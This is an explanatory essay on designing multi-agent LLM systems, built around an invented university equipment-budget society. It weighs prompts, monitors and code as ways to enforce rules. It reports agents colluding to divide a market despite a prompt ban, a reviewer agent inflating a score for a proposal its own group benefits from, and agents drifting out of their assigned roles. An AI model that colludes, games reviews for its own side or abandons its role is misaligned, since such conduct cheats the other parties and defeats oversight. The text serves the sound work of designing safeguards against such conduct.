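This society is an invented example of the working kind. A university has €100,000 for equipment each term. Eighteen research groups each have an LLM agent, which may request up to €10,000 and must review three proposals from other groups. A treasurer agent offers the money and an auditor agent checks the reviews. In total, there are 20 agents and 54 reviews.

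**Agents.** Three different LLMs each run six of the groups' agents, and every proposal gets one reviewer from each LLM. The auditor runs on a fourth. An agent remembers its group's needs and the current term's messages, which the system deletes when the term ends. Each group's agent aims to win money for its group and to review others fairly. These goals conflict because giving a rival a low score improves its own group's chances. The treasurer can rank proposals with simple arithmetic, but it needs an LLM when €4,000 is left and the next group wants a €9,000 microscope, so that it can ask whether a used one would do.

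**Interaction.** The agents use six types of message:

| Message | From and to | Allowed when | What it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call | Treasurer to all groups | The term starts | The deadline for proposals |
| Step down | Reviewer to auditor | The reviewer has not yet scored the proposal | Another agent will review it |
| Query | Auditor to reviewer | A review has arrived | The review is on hold |
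| Explain | Reviewer to auditor | The auditor has sent a query | The auditor can now decide |
| Offer | Treasurer to a group | The auditor has passed all 54 reviews | The amount on offer |
| Accept or decline | Group to treasurer | The group has an offer | Whether the money is committed |

Every message has fixed fields and a space for a comment, but only the fields count. If a group's agent comments "sounds good" without choosing "accept", it has not accepted anything.

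**Environment.** Two artefacts hold everything the agents share:

```
artefact     proposal_store
  property   proposal(Number, Owner, Text, Amount)
  property   reviewers(Number, Names)
  operation  submit(Text, Amount)
  operation  score(Number, Points, Reasons)
  operation  void(Number, Reviewer)
artefact     ledger
  property   balance(100000)
  operation  pay(Number, Amount)
```

The store draws the reviewers at random. It takes the owner's name from the account that submits the proposal, because an agent could write a false name in the text. Reviewers can read only the proposals they review, with the owner's name hidden, and cannot see other reviewers' scores until all 54 scores are in. Only the auditor can void a review, and only the treasurer can pay.

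*Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang et al., 2026) lists the current state as a separate element of an agent system, next to the team, shared resources, environment and coordination mechanisms. Here the store and the ledger contain most of the state. If the treasurer crashes halfway through the offers, its replacement can see which groups have received their money, but not which have an unanswered offer. The designer should therefore record offers in the store too.

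**Organisation.** The groups' agents each hold two roles:

| Role | Agents | Duty | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 18 | Submit no more than one proposal | None, because the store accepts only one |
| Reviewer | The same 18 | Score three proposals within a day | A warning, then half a point off its own group's score |
| Treasurer | 1 | Make the next offer within an hour | A member of staff takes over |
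| Auditor | 1 | Check each review within a day | A member of staff takes over |

### Prompt, monitor or code

The designer still has to decide whether to state each rule in a prompt, have a monitor detect violations and respond, or write code that makes violations impossible.

| Rule | Place | What follows if a model ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the equipment, not the prose | Prompt | Well-written proposals win more often, and perhaps nobody notices |
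| Step down if your group would benefit | Prompt and monitor | The auditor voids the review, if it spots the interest |
| Give reasons that fit the proposal | Monitor | The auditor queries the review and can void it |
| Meet the deadlines | Monitor | A timer triggers the sanction for that role |
| Submit no more than one proposal | Code | The store rejects the second |
| Don't look at other scores early | Code | The store returns nothing |
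| Don't score a proposal from your own account | Code | The store rejects the score |
| Make offers in order of average score | Code | The treasurer gets no form for any other proposal |
| Don't spend more than €100,000 | Code | The ledger rejects the payment |
| Have exactly one treasurer | Code | The system doesn't start |

Code works well for rules that a program can check from names, times and sums. When Chen and colleagues' software loads an organisation, for example, it checks that no more than one role is accountable for the result. The auditor handles rules that require judgement, but it is also an LLM and could make careless mistakes, so a member of staff should read a few reviews each term.

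An experiment on competition between firms suggests how far a prompt can be relied on to constrain agents. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, had pairs of LLM agents run rival firms that sold the same two products and chose how much of each to make in each round. The firms could raise their profits at the customers' expense by dividing the market, so that each had one product almost to itself. One version of the experiment had no rule against this, and another had a written ban in the prompt. In the third, a program without an LLM monitored the published quantities and responded to signs of collusion with warnings, then fines of 35 to 100 per cent of the round's profit, and finally suspension.

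Each version ran 90 times. Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of runs without a rule, 44 per cent with the ban and 6 per cent with the monitor. With GPT-5 Mini, the average level of collusion was higher under the ban than without it.

The monitor used some of the same measures of market division that the researchers used to score collusion, so both could have missed firms that colluded in another way. It also sent the firms their status every round, so some of the effect may have come from the reminders rather than the fines. Still, the result is a good reason not to rely on a prompt to enforce a rule that an agent gains by breaking. In the budget society, this applies most to the rule about stepping down.

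Dam, Mahala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams*, propose checking norms inside the agent's reasoning. Their design combines an AgentSpeak program with an LLM and stores the norms as structured data. The agent would first reject goals that conflict with a norm, then discard conflicting plans, such as one that writes a secret access key into the code, and finally monitor its actions. They have built the core of the individual agent but not yet the reasoning about norms. A research group that brings its own agent might leave this component out, so the store would still need its checks.

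*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) objects to assigning any roles in advance. People need retraining to change jobs, but an LLM agent can switch from architect to analyst without it, so the paper regards fixed roles as a human limitation that designers copy for no reason. In its pilot, agents with bounded autonomy scored 0.72 for quality, while those with almost complete autonomy scored 0.50. The argument is convincing for roles that describe expertise, but the treasurer's role limits who can spend money, which is useful however quickly the other agents could learn the job.

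### A reviewer scores its own proposal

Suppose the designer had put the ban on self-review only in the prompt. Three of the eighteen agents review each proposal, so if the store ignored ownership, the author would be among them one time in six, or for three of the eighteen proposals on average. If the robotics agent gives its own proposal 10 and the other two reviewers give it 6, the average is 7.3. An impartial third reviewer might also have given it 6, which would make the average 6. If the money runs out at an average of 7, the robotics proposal is funded and another group loses its equipment.

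The agent might break the rule by accident, because the proposal arrives without the owner's name and an agent that has lost its earlier messages may not recognise its own text. In the actual specification, the store compares the reviewer's account with the owner's and rejects the score if they match.

This check misses a less obvious conflict of interest. Robotics and chemistry want to share a laser, and the chemistry agent submits the proposal. The store records chemistry as the owner, so it lets the robotics agent review the proposal. Code enforces a rule only as the programmer expressed it, and this code excludes reviewers who use the same account as the owner but not those whose group would benefit.

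The robotics agent's prompt now requires it to step down, but it gives the laser a 10. The auditor reads in the proposal that robotics will use the laser on Tuesdays, sends a query, gets an unconvincing answer and voids the review. The store draws another agent that runs on the same LLM. Until the new review arrives, only 53 reviews are valid, so the treasurer can't make any offers and all eighteen groups have to wait. The delay is annoying, but much easier to put right than a payment for a laser that the university has already ordered.

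The half-point sanction would be unfair if the group never told its agent about the laser, because the agent could not have known that it should step down. In that case, the designer could add a field for partner groups to the proposal form. The store can check that field itself, so part of the rule moves from the monitor into code, although an applicant could still leave the field blank.

### Norms that nobody wrote

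A specification covers only the norms that its designer thought of. Researchers use the naming game to study how other norms arise. A program repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses a word from a fixed list. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) explains that both agents gain points if their words match and lose a smaller number if they don't, with no reward for agreement across the whole population. LLM populations still settle on one word, and they may prefer certain words as a group even when the individual agents start with no preference.

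Critics argued that this is indistinguishable from data leakage, in which the models repeat what they have read about such games. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) responds that small committed minorities also overturned an established word, as in experiments with people. That doesn't fully answer the critics, since the models may have read about those experiments too. The dispute matters a great deal for simulations but less for a working society, whose designer has to deal with an unplanned norm wherever it came from.

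*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) raises a different doubt, because it requires that a norm could have turned out otherwise. Above a certain population size, the shared preference becomes so strong that every run that reaches agreement ends with the same word. That size ranges from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. The largest populations consisted of simple simulated agents that used word probabilities taken from each LLM, so they may not behave exactly like real LLM agents.

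The budget society could develop such a norm if its reviewers came to treat 7 as the polite score for anything acceptable. Hiding the scores during a round slows this down, as it would slow the spread of cheating between agents. A designer could easily make it worse by warning any reviewer whose score is far from the other two. The warning is meant to catch careless reviews, but it would reward matching and turn reviewing into a naming game. A better check would be to slip in a few test proposals of known quality and see whether the better ones still get higher scores.

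### Roles that drift

An agent may also stop acting in its role. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations between pairs of agents, most of them a customer and a seller of hotel rooms, cars or supplies. Some customers began to talk like the seller and put together packages for themselves. This happened in 5 to 70 per cent of conversations, depending on the model, and began on average at about the eighth turn. The agents completed a deal in 93 per cent of all conversations, so a developer who counted only deals would have missed the problem.

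Extra reasoning hardly helped, and explicitly telling agents to represent only the customer did not remove the problem. Making agents state their role in a separate field of every message cut the rate to 9 per cent for the GPT and Claude models. The rates are probably lower now, because the models date from 2025 or earlier and GPT-5 was already among the most stable.

*SPASM* (2026) suggests that drift can grow because each agent's message becomes part of the other's input, so a small lapse by one makes a similar lapse by the other more likely. Long conversations can also cause drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which agents drifted from their instructions within eight rounds, possibly because the original prompt carries less weight as the text grows.

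Developers have tried to refresh the role during a conversation, with mixed results. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that shortening the history in long coding sessions did not reliably restore a model's usual manner, but inserting a single exchange as an anchor did. Most of that evidence comes from one session. When Shekkizhar and colleagues repeated the role every few turns, the conversation became disordered.

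In the budget society, the treasurer is the agent most at risk of drifting from its role, because it negotiates. After eight messages about the microscope, it might start arguing for the group that wants to buy it. The designer could add a role field to each message and limit a negotiation to three messages a side. If the treasurer drifts anyway, it may offer the group all of the last €4,000 when less would have been enough, but the ledger blocks any payment above that amount.

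### Many agents, one model

Three reviewers are useful because one may notice what another misses, but this is less likely if they all run on the same LLM. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) list this tendency to miss the same problems among the main risks, even when a single organisation controls every agent. They also warn that agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together.

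A standard formula shows how much independent opinion remains. If *n* agents have errors with an average correlation of *r*, they are worth as many independent agents as:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between forecasts from the same model, which made ten agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Across different models the correlation was 0.40, and ten agents were equivalent to 2.2. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found higher correlations for rough numerical estimates, 0.91 within a model and 0.59 between models. If reviewers behaved like the forecasters, three different LLMs would be equivalent to only 1.7 independent reviewers, compared with 1.3 for three copies of one LLM.

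Better models do not solve this by themselves. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026), three copies of a model drew conclusions about a teammate from its behaviour. With GPT-5.4-mini, a single copy was wrong in 32 per cent of cases, and all three were wrong in 16 per cent. With Claude Opus 5.5, these figures were 11 and 9 per cent, so when one copy was wrong, the other two were also wrong about four times in five.

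Shared errors sometimes cause fewer failures than independent ones. Suppose two agents are each right 80 per cent of the time. If a task fails when either is wrong, independent errors cause failure in 36 per cent of cases and fully shared errors in only 20 per cent. If it fails only when both are wrong, independent errors cause failure in 4 per cent of cases and fully shared errors still in 20 per cent. Review is closer to the second case, because each reviewer is there to catch what the others miss. Using different models also does not protect against collusion between agents. In the experiment with rival firms, pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

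### Systems that draw on organisational models

A few papers on LLM systems cite the older work on organisations. The companion paper to the market experiment, also called *Institutional AI* (2026), names AGR, MOISE+ and electronic institutions among its foundations. In the experiment, the rules are kept in a public file outside the agents. Each rule specifies whom it applies to, what they must do, when it applies and what happens if they don't comply. The monitor can impose only the sanctions listed in the file.

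*Agentic University* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for personal study and also cites AGR and MOISE+. Gürcan recommended organisational models for simulating societies, but this system is built for practical work. The student is a member of the organisation, alongside agents for planning, mentoring, assessment and replanning. They all use a shared study programme that records goals, activities, tests and progress. When the student struggles, the replanning agents may propose an extra lesson, but the system changes the programme only after the student agrees.

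Students who used Agentic University improved by an average of 12.2 points on a 50-point scale, compared with 5.6 for a group that used GenMentor, another multi-agent system. Both systems ask for approval before changing a student's path, so that rule can't explain the difference. The systems differ in many other ways, and Fan and colleagues compared only the complete systems. In a separate test with 96 simulated students, an LLM judge rated Agentic University's programmes much higher for their assessments but barely higher for their fit to the individual student.

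The replanning role also has the same weakness as other reviewers that share a model. Three evaluators with different prompts estimate the student's progress and discuss it only if their estimates differ too much. In the tests of revised programmes, the whole system ran on one small model, Gemini 3 Flash. If all three evaluators misread an answer in the same way, their estimates agree and no discussion starts.
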